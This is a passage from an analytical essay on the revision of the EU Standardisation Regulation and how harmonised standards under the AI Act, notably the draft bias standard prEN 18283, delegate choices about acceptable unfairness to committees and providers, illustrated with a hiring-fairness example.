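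In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposed revision on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software. The proposal would create a Chief Standardisation Officer and add requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, as well as provisions on access to standards. The reasons Adach gives for the reform include uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and problems with access.

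Small firms are less satisfied. *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a press release from their association SMEunited published by EUbusiness, warns that the proposal could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation. In December, Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) welcomed the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation of small firms.

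The aims of speed and inclusion partly conflict. A shorter project costs a small organisation less overall, but leaves less time to find an expert and respond to a thousand comments. Opening the system to other organisations could bring in open-source developers, who rarely join national committees, but it could equally bring in industry consortia with no consumer or union members. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, so it will probably come too late for the first group of AI standards.

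### Should a committee decide how much unfairness is acceptable?

More openness would not settle whether technical committees should make these decisions at all. Under the EU's system, legislators are meant to make the political choices and standards bodies to add technical details. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that the AI Act instead "effectively delegates political decisions" to the standards bodies. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, acknowledges in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the system has produced more than 3,600 harmonised standards, but considers it ill-equipped for risks such as those from AI.

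The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the draft's interpretation of fairness will in effect determine what compliance means.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs as technicians, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the required skills. Software that makes no mistakes selects these 80 people. The result is fair by one common measure, because every qualified applicant succeeds regardless of sex, but unfair by another, because the women's selection rate is only 60% of the men's. To raise this to 80%, the employer would have to accept ten women without the required skills or turn away 13 qualified men. No improvement in the software can satisfy both measures while the applicants' skills differ this much. An engineer can calculate the effects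 of each option, but choosing between them means deciding who should bear the consequences of women's unequal access to technical training.

A committee can avoid this choice by leaving it to the provider, as the draft on risk management does with acceptable risk. The decision then passes from the legislature to the committee to the provider, which has the least claim of the three to make it. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that a separate benchmarking institute could take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately.

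The Commission reviews every standard before citing it. It checks whether the requirements agree with EU law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and include reproducible tests. This review should catch a standard that contradicts the Act, but it is much less useful on questions the Act leaves open, such as how large a difference between men and women is acceptable. The Commission says it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements, so a limit of 80% and a limit of 90% could both pass its review. If the Parliament or a member state objected to either limit, it would also have to show that the standard falls short of the law.

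Harmonised standards are also voluntary, so a provider with a better method can use it. This doesn't help the applicants, who have no say in which method the provider chooses. Most providers will prefer the standard because it brings a presumption of conformity, which is also why the Court in *James Elliott* treated a voluntary text as part of EU law.

Legislators can set limits without writing the test methods. This weakens the best argument for the committees, which is that legislators lack the technical knowledge to write such rules and could not update them quickly enough. EU toy safety law, for example, limits how much lead a toy may release, and a standard specifies how a laboratory measures it. For recruitment software, the law could likewise specify which measure of fairness applies and how large a difference a provider must justify. The committee would then decide how many applications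 to test and how to handle missing data.

Fairness is harder to regulate this way than lead, because the same difference can be justified for one job and discriminatory for another. Existing equality law judges such differences case by case. Napolitano describes how the Dutch human rights institute and the French equality regulator both found in 2025 that Facebook's algorithm discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements. They did not need a harmonised standard to find this, but they did so only after the advertisements had run. A legal limit above which providers must justify a difference would apply earlier and still leave room for context.

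The objection to delegation is therefore convincing for limits on unfairness but much less so for methods of measuring it. Until legislators set such limits, the committee should at least require providers to publish the measure and limit they chose, so that equality bodies and courts can challenge them.
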